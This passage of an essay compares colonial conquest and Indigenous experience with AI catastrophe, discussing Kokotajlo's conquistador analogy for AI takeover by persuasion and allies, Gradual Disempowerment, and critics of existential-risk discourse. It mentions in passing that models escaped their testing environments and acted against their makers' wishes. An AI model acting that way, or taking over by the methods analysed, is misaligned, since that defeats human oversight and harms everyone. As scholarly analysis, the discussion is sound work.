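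King sees AI as the latest use of a "colonial playbook" whose three steps are "Infiltrate, Occupy, Exploit". King cites Krystal Two Bulls, an Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne activist, who describes the data centres that companies want to build on Native land as modern settler colonialism. Sangma writes that older technologies "have been the bridge to AI" and that the prejudices built into them will carry over into AI.

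Not every Indigenous author plays down what is new. In the essay on colonisation, Whaanga quotes a prediction by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, of a transformation "unlike anything humankind has experienced before". This is consistent with Whaanga's question about a new coloniser, because a technology may be new even if the people who control it behave in familiar ways.

### Who would cause it

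When Whaanga and other Māori experts first discussed Matamua's question, they wondered whether an AI could "be used to colonize" anyone. The phrase implies that somebody is using the AI. King agrees that AI on its own is "simply a tool", but thinks it becomes a dangerous weapon in the hands of "the colonial West".

Ruth Irwin, a New Zealand philosopher of European descent, takes a similar view in *Decolonising Technological Futures*, a 2019 paper she published with the Māori leader Te Haumoana White. White is the ariki, or paramount chief, of Poutama, on the west coast of the North Island. The paper sets a conversation about Māori land beside *Life 3.0*, a book on advanced AI by the physicist Max Tegmark. Irwin wrote the passages about Tegmark, and White speaks only about land, law and government, so it would be wrong to cite White as a Māori critic of AI risk.

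Tegmark's book opens with a story about a few programmers who keep a powerful AI locked away from the internet. They use it to get rich, influence the media and steer elections, until they run the world. Irwin treats this as Tegmark's ideal. A reviewer she quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, thought Tegmark was exploring many scenarios without promoting any of them, which is a better reading. But Irwin notices that the programmers take over the world with an AI that never escapes their control. If their rule were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

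Irwin concludes that AI has no mind of its own and is "a very useful tool for elites". She thinks it might do some good if the United Nations or a Green party controlled it. Her view of AI as a mindless tool was easier to believe in 2019, before models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments, which ordinary tools don't do. But powerful people at the two companies chose to build the models and decided how to test them, so the companies are still responsible for what happened, even if nobody ordered it.

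Worrell has since worked with Bronwyn Carlson, an Aboriginal scholar at the same university, on a study of how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people deal with AI. *Relational Futures* reports the first results from an online survey with 36 respondents and from yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. These are too few people to represent Indigenous Australians as a whole. The title of *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell 2026) comes from what one participant said about AI. According to the paper, participants have little trust in AI and are often willing to refuse it, and they know that automation can make decisions faster but also harder to see and question. Carlson and Worrell compare this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which computers issued false debts to people on welfare.

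Carlson and Worrell also showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether such a system might help people reconnect with their culture. Participants bluntly asked whom the Elder would speak for and answer to. Elders have authority because their community has known them for years and can hold them to their obligations, and Carlson and Worrell conclude that a machine cannot have that kind of relationship.

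Carlson and Worrell's article doesn't discuss extinction, but people who fear losing control of AI also worry about handing decisions to something nobody can hold accountable. Robodebt was a small version of this, with the important difference that people were eventually able to stop it.

The authors' views about who or what is to blame lead them to different remedies.

| Author | Main source of the danger | Remedy |
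|---|---|---|
| Sangma | States and companies with a record of taking Indigenous land | Strong regulation that puts people on the margins first |
| Lewis and colleagues | A narrow idea of intelligence | Build other kinds of AI under Indigenous leadership |
| King | Colonialism and capitalism | Stop using generative AI and resist data centres |
| Carlson and Worrell | Institutions that nobody can hold to account | Give Indigenous people authority over how AI is governed |

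The sharpest disagreement is about whether to use AI at all. King wants readers to delete their ChatGPT accounts at once, because every user brings the companies money. Lewis and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that staying away only strengthens the people who already control the technology. One of Carlson and Worrell's participants shared this fear, saying "My biggest concern is that we get left behind".

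It makes sense for Indigenous people to help design AI if the main danger is that it will repeat old injustices. If the main danger is extinction, their taking part reduces it only if that changes how the most powerful systems behave, or whether companies build them at all. Carlson and Worrell write that the way forward is "less about slowing technology down" than about deciding what it is for and whom it serves. People who fear extinction would have to disagree if they thought those decisions would take longer than building the AI they fear.

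Slowing the companies down would also require governments to act, and several of these writers have little faith in governments. Sangma asks for strong state regulation but also writes that, given their records, nobody can expect states to regulate AI ethically. White, who has dealt with a similar problem on Poutama's land, told Irwin that anyone who relies on the government to stay alive will die. But he also expects companies to look after the environment only when somebody forces them to, and the road-building firm paying to replant six hectares of his family's land is doing so to make up for damage at a quarry. He advises people to keep away from the government in general and "use them as you need to use them".

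## Whether an AI catastrophe would be without precedent

Blanchard writes that the world ended long ago, and Whyte complains that people mistake old injustices for new crises. Both cast doubt on the word "unprecedented", but neither sets out a formal argument about AI. Such an argument might run like this:

1. Many peoples have already lost most of their members, their self-government or the world they knew.
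2. An AI catastrophe would consist of losses like these.
3. A disaster that consists of familiar losses is not new in kind, even if it has a new cause or strikes more people.
4. So an AI catastrophe would not be new in kind.

Much about an AI catastrophe could still be new, since AI would be a new cause and no earlier disaster has ended every people's world at once. But if the argument is right, Bostrom is wrong to suggest that nobody has any experience to draw on.

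### The losses that have already happened

The history of colonisation supports the claim that peoples have suffered such losses, though some writers on AI overlook this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, predict human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* addresses the hope that AI would keep some people, as people kept some horses after the invention of the car. The number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. According to the page, the same collapse among humans "would be the worst thing that has happened in human history".

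An AI catastrophe would be without precedent for humanity as a whole, because it would mean more than six billion deaths. But if Koch and colleagues are roughly right, the peoples of the Americas lost a larger share of their population in a single century than horses did.

But few peoples lost everything at once. The Jemez lost most of their population but still live in the same part of New Mexico. The Potawatomi at Twin Lakes lost their homeland, but most of them survived the march. Aboriginal Tasmanians probably come closest to suffering every kind of loss within one lifetime. Their history is a closer match than most for a severe AI catastrophe, which could also bring several kinds of loss together.

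### What extinction would add

Whether an AI catastrophe would consist of such losses depends on the catastrophe. If AI killed nine people in ten and the rest rebuilt, the Americas after 1492 would be a fairly close precedent. If it killed everyone, the argument would have to treat losing everyone as the same kind of loss as losing most people. Parfit compared the two wars to argue that these losses are very different.

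Human extinction would differ from the apocalypses that colonised peoples have lived through because nobody would be left to remember what happened, rebuild or seek redress. Every recovery by a colonised people has depended on survivors, and Gross could write that Indians survived the apocalypse only because some of them did.

One reply is that the end was final for the nations that colonisation wiped out entirely. They have no living members to ask for their land back. For their last members, the end may have felt much as human extinction would. But other peoples outlived those nations, and some remembered them. Historians can still find their names in mission registers. Human extinction would be different because nobody would survive to remember the dead or study the records they left.

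Defenders of the argument can also object to discounting a catastrophe because a people survived it. Congress designed termination to end the Menominee as a legal nation, and it failed because they fought it. It would be wrong to conclude from their success that the policy was less serious than it looked. This is a good reason not to play down what colonisers did, but it doesn't make the two outcomes any more alike.

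A better reply is that although the outcome would be new, the events leading up to it might not be. Many peoples have met newcomers who seemed useful, made promises and exploited quarrels among them, and a takeover by AI might begin the same way. Bostrom is right that nobody can learn by trial and error from an extinction, but people can still learn from earlier cases in which a stronger group gained power over a weaker one.

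The argument that an AI catastrophe would have precedent is weak for human extinction, which would be unlike any past catastrophe because it would leave no survivors. The argument is much stronger for a catastrophe that some people survive.

### When a society no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any machine rebelling. In its account, economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output in the United States for more than a century. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order.

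AI could remove that need. If it does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers will lose business to those that don't. Governments would then collect more taxes from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Governments with AI armies and police forces would also not have to worry that soldiers or officers might side with a crowd.

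People could try to use one system to repair another, but this may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

In the milder version of this future, people are comfortable but have little say. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford even necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could be permanent and might end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

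The paper uses an Indigenous example once, to illustrate the milder outcome. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways livelier than ever, because artists have modern tools and can reach a wider audience, yet these cultures are marginal within modern states. Human culture might flourish in the same way beside a much larger machine culture. The comparison is fair, but it starts after the damage was done and leaves out how those cultures became marginal. The sections on the economy and the state, where the parallel is closer, don't mention Indigenous peoples.

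Native nations around the Great Lakes lost the protection people get from being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues write is hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence". While the fur trade lasted, Europeans there needed Native hunters, and rival empires needed Native allies in their wars, so they had to bargain with Native nations, however dishonestly. By the 1830s the imperial wars were over, American farmers wanted the land itself, and the government turned to removal. Other things had changed too, including the number of settlers, so this is not a clean test of the theory, but it is what the theory would predict for people whom a powerful state no longer needs.

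The United States still needed its other citizens, and that made a difference. The Menominee could win restoration in 1973 by persuading legislators who answered to voters. Indigenous peoples could also take their case abroad, as they did in the long campaign for the United Nations declaration. If AI displaced people from every economy and government, there might be no voters worth persuading and no outside power to appeal to. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about past tyrannies, which always relied on people and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic human needs.

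Permanent loss of control would therefore be new in being permanent, but nobody living through it could observe that. A Menominee woman born in the 1840s who died in old age never saw her nation recover the land it had lost, and she could not know what later generations would win back. People under AI rule would also have to decide whether to resist, adapt or teach their children the old ways without knowing whether their situation would ever change. Indigenous peoples have been making these decisions for centuries, so their experience is a precedent for this kind of catastrophe, even if it turned out to last for ever.

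### Whether people would let it happen

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would lose power so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that the people in them rarely organise, fight back or change their minds. He coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, perhaps before it arrives.

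This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests and explain why each might stop working. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and a state with enough AI could predict unrest and suppress it. But Jedlička is right that the scenario contains very little open conflict.

Colonial history supports both sides. Indigenous peoples resisted almost everywhere, as Jedlička would expect. Their resistance often changed the terms on which they lost, which can matter a great deal to the people involved. The Menominee, for example, avoided removal to Minnesota but still lost nearly all their land.

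### Conquest as a model for AI takeover

Some people who worry about AI already treat colonisation as a precedent. The most detailed example is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later worked at OpenAI. He argued from three European conquests of the early sixteenth century that an AI would not need godlike powers to take over the world. He was responding to the view that an AI starting out in one laboratory with little money would have to become stronger than everyone else combined.

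| Conqueror | Target | European force | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | About 500 at first | Many Native allies; smallpox during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | The larger Inca empire | 168 at first | Civil war and an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Key ports around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Local allies; no epidemic |

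Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage and governed through him. Then the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. When the city rose against the Spaniards, they fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs.

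According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Native warriors for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. By those figures, about 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was Native.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came mostly from experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home.

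He infers that an AI might take over with a modest advantage. It could start with few resources and little knowledge of the world, as Cortés did. Rival AIs might succeed even while competing with one another, since the conquistadors also fought among themselves. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough, without new weapons. The war might instead be between two groups of people, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

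Three successes can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo himself warns that the cases don't prove anything about AI and that he is not a historian. He denies cherry-picking them, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But Cortés and Pizarro nearly failed, and when asked about conquistadors who did fail, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

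### How much smallpox mattered

Several readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that a society that has lost 90% of its people has more or less stopped existing as a civilisation, so its defeat is weak evidence of what a small force can normally do. If disease was the main cause, people who fear AI should think less about clever diplomacy and more about engineered pandemics.

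Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the Aztec population would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that Afonso won without an epidemic. He still conceded part of the point and added a caveat limiting the essay's lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

Before doing most of this reading, he published his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, where he gave an 80% chance that he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards, he thought the chance was definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, partly because Cortés had controlled Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and because the disease also killed many Tlaxcalans.

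That timing counts against the strongest version of Barnett's objection. The 90% loss took a century and several epidemics, not just the one in 1520. But the 1520 epidemic may still have killed a third or more of Mexico's people, including many leaders, in the middle of a war. These answers also rely on a nineteenth-century book, which a commenter thought was a poor guide. Kokotajlo's opinion that Cortés might have won anyway is reasonable, but nobody can test it.

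### Taking power by persuasion

In June 2020 Kokotajlo summed up his view in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He said military takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler doesn't have to defeat everybody at once, because each victory brings new allies for the next fight, and former enemies may join the winning side.

An audience member suggested that Spanish armour had been close to a godlike power, because Aztec weapons couldn't pierce it. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that plenty of them died in battle.

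The talk describes a takeover that people might not recognise until late, and it brings his account closer to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In both, people hand over power because it seems useful at the time. The main difference is that Cortés intended to rule, while the AI systems in the later paper need not intend anything.

### Hawking's aliens and the Aztecs' guns

Another well-known comparison, Stephen Hawking's remark about Columbus, is much briefer and was about aliens. Yunkaporta's comment recalls it. Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, reports him saying that a visit from aliens would be like Columbus's landing, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". Hawking repeated the comparison in a 2016 documentary, according to National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018). The conquerors are also aliens in the passage that TweakTown quotes from his interview with the Spanish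 newspaper *El País*. Hawking discussed the danger of AI in the same interview, so the comparison could easily be mistaken for a warning about AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares use conquest as an analogy for AI. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they predict that a superintelligence would use technology people didn't think was possible, and add, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." The Aztec comparison is one of several illustrations. Quirk notes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that the same chapter imagines an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator.

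Guns are a poor example. Spanish firearms took about two minutes to reload, as Kokotajlo pointed out in his talk, and most of the fighting was with swords. After his reading, he ranked horses first, then steel armour and steel weapons, then guns. He thought the small ships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might rank higher still. Horses still support the general point about surprise, since the Aztecs had never seen them either.

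A more serious problem is that the Aztecs didn't all die. More than a million people in Mexico still speak their language, Nahuatl. The comparison supports the claim that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but not the claim in the book's title that everyone would die, for which Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument. The one on the book's website is that an AI would have no use for people, because it could do more with their matter and energy in another arrangement, and that it would be unlikely to care about people for their own sake. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book also makes a comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land.

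That example resembles settler colonialism more than the fall of Tenochtitlan does. Cortés had a reason to keep people alive, because he wanted subjects who would work and pay tribute. Settlers in Tasmania did not have that reason, because they wanted the grassland for sheep.

Analogies like these can make a danger easier to imagine, but they can't show that it is real. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the matter, and Barnett also raised the objection about disease. Their complaint is still fair, at least about the Aztec analogy.

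### Allies with plans of their own

These comparisons usually cast AI as Cortés and humanity as the Aztecs. They mostly leave out the Tlaxcalans and the other Native peoples who made up nearly all of the army that fought the Aztecs. In Kokotajlo's essay, such allies appear mainly as evidence of Spanish cunning. A commenter on his talk, drawing on the historian Matthew Restall, objected that the peoples of Mexico had their own wars and looked for allies against the strongest local power, and were never a single mass for the Spaniards to manipulate. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view in 1521, they had used the Spaniards to destroy an old enemy.

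The local groups that allied with the Spaniards were not simply fools, because some groups did better than others out of the conquest. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, but Tlaxcala kept a favoured status, and the new rulers left most local power structures in place for years.

This suggests a different way people might lose control of AI. Companies and governments adopt it to beat their rivals, and many will believe they are the ones using it. Some might be right for a long time. If the Tlaxcalans are a guide, the people who help an AI gain power may have sensible reasons for each step, and those reasons will come from human conflicts that began long before the AI existed.

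### Resistance and survival

Native resistance also lasted much longer than the siege of Tenochtitlan. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, although he couldn't retake the capital. By Kokotajlo's own account, Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. A commenter on the talk said the last Native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

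Another commenter, replying to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, said that the Spaniards had not really conquered anything. In this account, they brought down two fairly new and very unpopular empires with local help, then controlled much less territory than their propaganda claimed. They did worse against the Maya, who were divided into many small states and had no single ruler to capture.

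Kokotajlo replied that a people has been conquered once its "window of opportunity" to throw out the invaders has closed, even if the worst effects take a century to arrive. He fears that humanity will have a similar window, possibly a short one, to make AI safe, and says "we're screwed" if it closes.

This makes sense as a warning to act early. It's also a reasonable definition of conquest, because a people may be unable to expel its invaders long before it feels the full effects. But it treats everything after that moment as a single bad outcome. Manco Inca's descendants, like the Menominee and the Maya, lived on for centuries afterward, and it mattered a great deal to them how much land, language and self-government they could keep. There would be no such period if AI killed everyone, but if people lose control and live, most of what they care about will be decided in the time that follows.

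### Who sends the ships

Cortés depended on Spanish resources and backing, and his conquest was profitable for its sponsors even though they did not control it. Spain had an empire in the Caribbean, the crown wanted gold, and a governor had at first supported the expedition. Cortés defied the governor, but after he won, the crown made him governor of what he had taken.

A comparison between only AI and humanity leaves out any counterpart to the crown. A few very large American companies, backed by banks, investors and government agencies, control leading AI research, and Jedlička describes a parallel effort by the Chinese state. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that in modern times, those who want to go through can hire others to open the door.

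King and Sangma would go further and put the companies and states in Cortés's place, with AI as his horses and steel. That comparison fits a catastrophe in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. It fits less well if the systems act against their makers' wishes, as some already had by the autumn of 2026. In that case the companies look more like the Spanish governor, who helped launch Cortés's expedition and then couldn't call it back, though people would still have made the decision to launch.

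### What the Incas had not heard

Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out for Peru, but according to the history Kokotajlo read, the Incas knew nothing about what had happened in Mexico. Their emperor, Atahualpa, let the Spaniards through his defences and met them with unarmed followers. After Pizarro captured him, his generals kept obeying his orders. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo counts these as three mistakes that Inca rulers would not have made if they had known about the Aztecs.

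He may be too confident about that, since rulers often ignore good advice. But Japan's government had followed events abroad through Dutch traders, who warned it that American warships were coming before they arrived in 1853, and Japan kept its independence. Greater political unity and a less greedy opponent probably helped as well.

The Incas had never faced the Spaniards before, but other peoples had, and they could have told the Incas what to expect if anyone had carried the news south in time.

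## Whether an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone alike

Comparisons between AI and the conquistadors usually put all of humanity in the place of the Aztecs. Warnings that AI threatens "us all" do much the same. This wording makes the danger sound equally shared, but people can share a danger in some ways and not in others.

Suppose a badly built dam stands above a town. If it bursts, everyone in the town may drown, including the dam's owner. But only the owner's company built it, the shareholders saved money on the concrete, and a few officials approved the plans. Who would die is a separate question from who creates the danger, who gains from taking the risk, and who decides what to do about it, and saying that "the town is in danger" answers only the first.

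### Whose idea of the human

The Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter asks whom people have in mind when they say "human". Her work belongs to Black Caribbean thought, not Indigenous scholarship, but the conquest of the Americas is central to it. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) calls the Western middle class's idea of a human being "Man". She objects that this idea "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself".

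In her history, medieval Europeans took the Christian as their model of a human being, and their outsiders were heretics, infidels and pagans. Renaissance thinkers replaced the Christian with the rational subject of a state, which helped rulers escape the Church's authority and helped make modern science possible. But the new model also required outsiders, and Europeans gave that role to the peoples whose land they were taking in the Americas and to the Africans they enslaved. The Spanish scholar Ginés de Sepúlveda thought Spaniards differed from Indigenous Americans almost as much as men differ from monkeys.

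Later Europeans redefined "Man" in biological terms. In a conversation published in *Sylvia Wynter* (McKittrick, 2015), Wynter describes the modern version as an economic creature, a breadwinner and investor who overcomes scarcity. By that standard, people who are poor or colonised look like failures of natural selection.

Wynter's clearest example is a 2007 report in *Time* magazine, which said that human activities were warming the planet. She objects that the Masai of East Africa "have nothing to do with global warming!" She blames the way of life of the Western middle class, which elites in the former colonies copied after independence, and she counts herself among those elites. She borrows a question that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida asked in 1968, "But who, 'we'?" If scientists and economists blame the wrong "we", she expects their remedies to hurt the poor most, who already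 suffer most from the damage.

Wynter wants to keep the idea of a common humanity. She puts the well-being of the whole species before that of "Man", and she repeats Einstein's warning that nuclear weapons were carrying the species towards "unparalleled catastrophe". Her argument is therefore compatible with the claim that AI could kill everyone. It applies when a speaker goes from saying that a danger threatens all human beings to saying that human beings in general created it.

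That step is even less justified for AI than for the climate. Wynter wrote in 2003 that a fifth of the world's people caused 75% of its pollution, which still meant more than a billion people. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems. Their customers help pay for them, as King complains, but using a chatbot doesn't give them control over what the companies train next.

### Blaming human nature

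In *Earth beyond repair*, Gergan, Smith and Vasudevan (2020) find a similar "we" in American disaster films. They compare three familiar plots, in which a great flood, a nuclear war or overpopulation ruins the world, with the dates geologists have proposed for the start of the Anthropocene. These stories put the apocalypse in the present or the future, although many peoples have already been through one. They also tend to blame it on a "universal human frailty", such as greed or short-sightedness, which leaves nobody in particular responsible.

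Gergan, Smith and Vasudevan call this a "darkly ironic reversal" of history. They think the sense of planetary crisis also contains a fear that people of other races will take over the Earth and white civilisation will decline.

Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, notice that in the usual story of climate change, humanity is both the victim under threat and the unintentional cause of the harm. Using the same word for both makes it easy to go from "everyone is in danger" to "everyone did this".

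People talk about AI in this way when they say that humanity is building its own successor or can't stop itself, though most people aren't building AI at all. The talk of frailty is partly right, since companies and governments that fear their rivals may take risks they would all prefer to avoid. But this weakness lies in the relations between a small number of organisations, and laws or agreements could change those more easily than they could change human nature.

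Films are also poor evidence of what AI researchers believe. A warning doesn't have to rely on human frailty. In warning of catastrophe, Coxon blamed two companies by name, which kept the question of who would die separate from the question of who was causing the danger.

### Hunter-gatherers in the refuge

Critics also ask what people who write about catastrophe want to save. The angriest exchange over this is about a few sentences by the American economist Robin Hanson.

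*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) considers how humanity might survive a disaster that killed nearly everybody. Hanson assumes that at least a hundred survivors would have to live near one another, and notes that groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. A hundred people can't support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and most books would be useless to them. They might have to hunt and gather first, take up farming once there were enough of them, and return to industry much later. Hanson therefore suggests filling a refuge with people who already live by foraging or small-scale farming, and giving them the tools they normally use.

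Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticized this idea in a 2020 article in the journal *International Relations*. Neither writes as an Indigenous scholar. Their title contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with "BIPOC futurisms", meaning futures imagined by Black people, Indigenous people and other people of colour. Davidson lists them among green thinkers who argue that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis.

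Mitchell and Chaudhury accuse many writers on the end of the world of wanting to rebuild and improve "existing power structures" after a disaster. They say some of these writers see European and American society as the height of human development and fear falling back from it, and that many treat people of colour as "instruments or objects of sacrifice" for the future these writers want. The accusations appear in passages that Hanson quotes on his blog, each of which uses him as the example. Mitchell and Chaudhury claim that he "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving living people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate.

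Hanson replied that if someone planning a long hike through a remote area said a hunter-gatherer would make a good guide, listeners would assume they meant to hire one. He said he had proposed hiring foragers and farmers, and paying them enough to gain their consent. He added that he didn't much care about their race or the race of the people who would later fill the world, and asked how repopulating the Earth with people of colour could possibly promote whiteness.

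The original chapter does not support the charge of slavery, since it describes no owners, guards or force. Hanson writes that the people in the refuge would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully", which most naturally means self-disciplined. A commenter on his post guessed that Mitchell and Chaudhury had read it as disciplined by somebody else. Their quotation also stops just before Hanson suggests rotating people in and out to keep their skills fresh, which sounds more like shift work than imprisonment.

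They also misreport Hanson's 20,000-year figure, saying he calculates that survivors could return to a hunter-gatherer stage within that time and then progress from there. In the chapter, survivors start as hunter-gatherers, and 20,000 years is how long humanity would take to regain today's population and productivity once it was growing as fast as early farming societies did.

But the chapter doesn't mention pay or consent, which Hanson now says were part of his proposal. It includes the hunter-gatherers in what a refuge should "stock", after libraries, machines and seeds. They would come from "a well protected region where they practiced simple lifestyles", but Hanson doesn't explain who would protect the region or whether its people could leave. He also suggests testing refuges by isolating "real people" near them for long periods.

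Hanson may write about everyone this way. He counts skills as a kind of capital, and elsewhere in the chapter he considers how to restart humanity from a single fertile woman. Still, many of today's hunter-gatherers are Indigenous, and governments have often moved Indigenous peoples for what they called a greater good. Given that history, readers have good reason to ask about consent.

On the central accusation, Hanson describes his chapter more accurately than his critics do, though he also says it makes a job offer, which it does not. Their other charges are partly right. He does treat hunting, farming and industry as steps on a single path, which survivors would have to "retrace". This treats living hunter-gatherers as a backup copy of everyone's past, a habit that Whyte has found even among allies of Indigenous peoples.

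The claim that Hanson wants to restore existing power structures has less support. He writes that on a cosmic scale it hardly matters whether humanity takes one thousand or a hundred thousand years to return to its present level of development, so long as somebody survives. His question about whiteness is also a good one, because the foragers' descendants would inherit the Earth. Mitchell and Chaudhury could answer that the plan still leads back to industrial society, regardless of whose descendants run it. But the plan would then restore whiteness only if industrial society is inherently white, which is hard to believe when so many of the world's factories are in Asia.

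Chipato and Chandler report that another scholar, Delf Rothe, objects to theorists who value Indigenous knowledge only as far as white people can use it to survive. This objection fits the refuge better than the charge of slavery does. Hanson would at least put the hunter-gatherers inside the refuge, where they would live if the plan worked. But other people would have designed it, chosen who went in and decided when to open the door.

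The futurisms in Mitchell and Chaudhury's title belong to a larger body of work that includes the Indigenous science fiction Dillon collected. According to Chipato and Chandler, these writers look for better futures in the lives of people whom modern society has exploited or pushed aside. The pair doubt that this is enough, because they think such visions often fail to address the violence of the present and leave its foundations intact. They would rather focus on ending the current "world of antiblackness" than on imagining a replacement.

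They use "world" to mean an order of society, so they aren't hoping for anyone's death. But a machine that ended human life would kill the people they want to free from that order, so none of these futures could follow.

### Suspicion of the people who warn

Syed Mustafa Ali, who works on computing and race at the Open University in Britain, calls the existential risk from AI "purported" in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024). He extends his earlier work on the subject, which includes an argument about "White Crisis", his name for the anxiety white people feel when others challenge their dominance. He suggests that talk of an AI apocalypse may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping that dominance.

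Like Wynter, Ali thinks that Europeans came to see themselves as fully human by treating others as less than human. He argues that as those others press their claim to be human, a new line appears between ordinary and technologically enhanced humans, and white people again expect to be above it. On this account, hopes of becoming more than human and fears of a machine apocalypse belong to the same project, and people who helped create the danger can present themselves as saviours. In support, he describes the community that discusses these ideas as mostly white, male and Western. He cites a 2017 magazine feature about people guarding the Earth against catastrophe, which pictured six white Europeans.

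Ali acknowledges that white anxiety is only one of several causes. His theory fits people who want to upgrade themselves better than it fits Coxon, who accused his own former employer of gambling with people's lives. It also doesn't easily explain Sangma, a Garo writer with no stake in white dominance, who thinks experts' fears of extinction are well founded. Even if Ali is right about the motives behind a warning, the warning could still be true. His evidence is more useful on the question of who decides what to do about a danger, because the people who describe the danger have an early advantage in making that decision.

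In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) remark that they have never seen anyone in the field of existential risk discuss what "existential" means. Philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon used existential thought to study how people of a particular sex and skin colour experience the world. On that approach, people never face risk on identical terms, because societies protect some bodies and expose others. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering", such as colonialism and racism.

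"Only" goes too far. A new virus or a hostile machine could kill people who had never suffered oppression, and it would make sense to stop either one. Schuster and Woods admit that existential philosophy won't prevent catastrophes by itself. Their call for more collective decision-making and consent, perhaps through some kind of planetary government, is more helpful because it addresses who decides.

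In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't mention human beings. It refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include machines. Read literally, the definition allows humans to disappear without an existential catastrophe if the right kind of intelligence replaces them. Few people who hear a warning about "humanity" would expect that. The definition also helps explain why, as Schuster and Woods notice, superintelligence is both what people in the field most fear and part of what they hope for.

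They add that researchers talk of aligning machines with human values although humans have struggled to align their values with one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to serve humanity as a whole, but less so for preventing extinction, since people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want to be killed.

### Extinction kills everyone

That agreement supports a simple reply to all these critics. If AI kills everyone, it will kill the Garo and the Krenak along with the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. So preventing extinction benefits every people, including those who distrust the experts warning about it.

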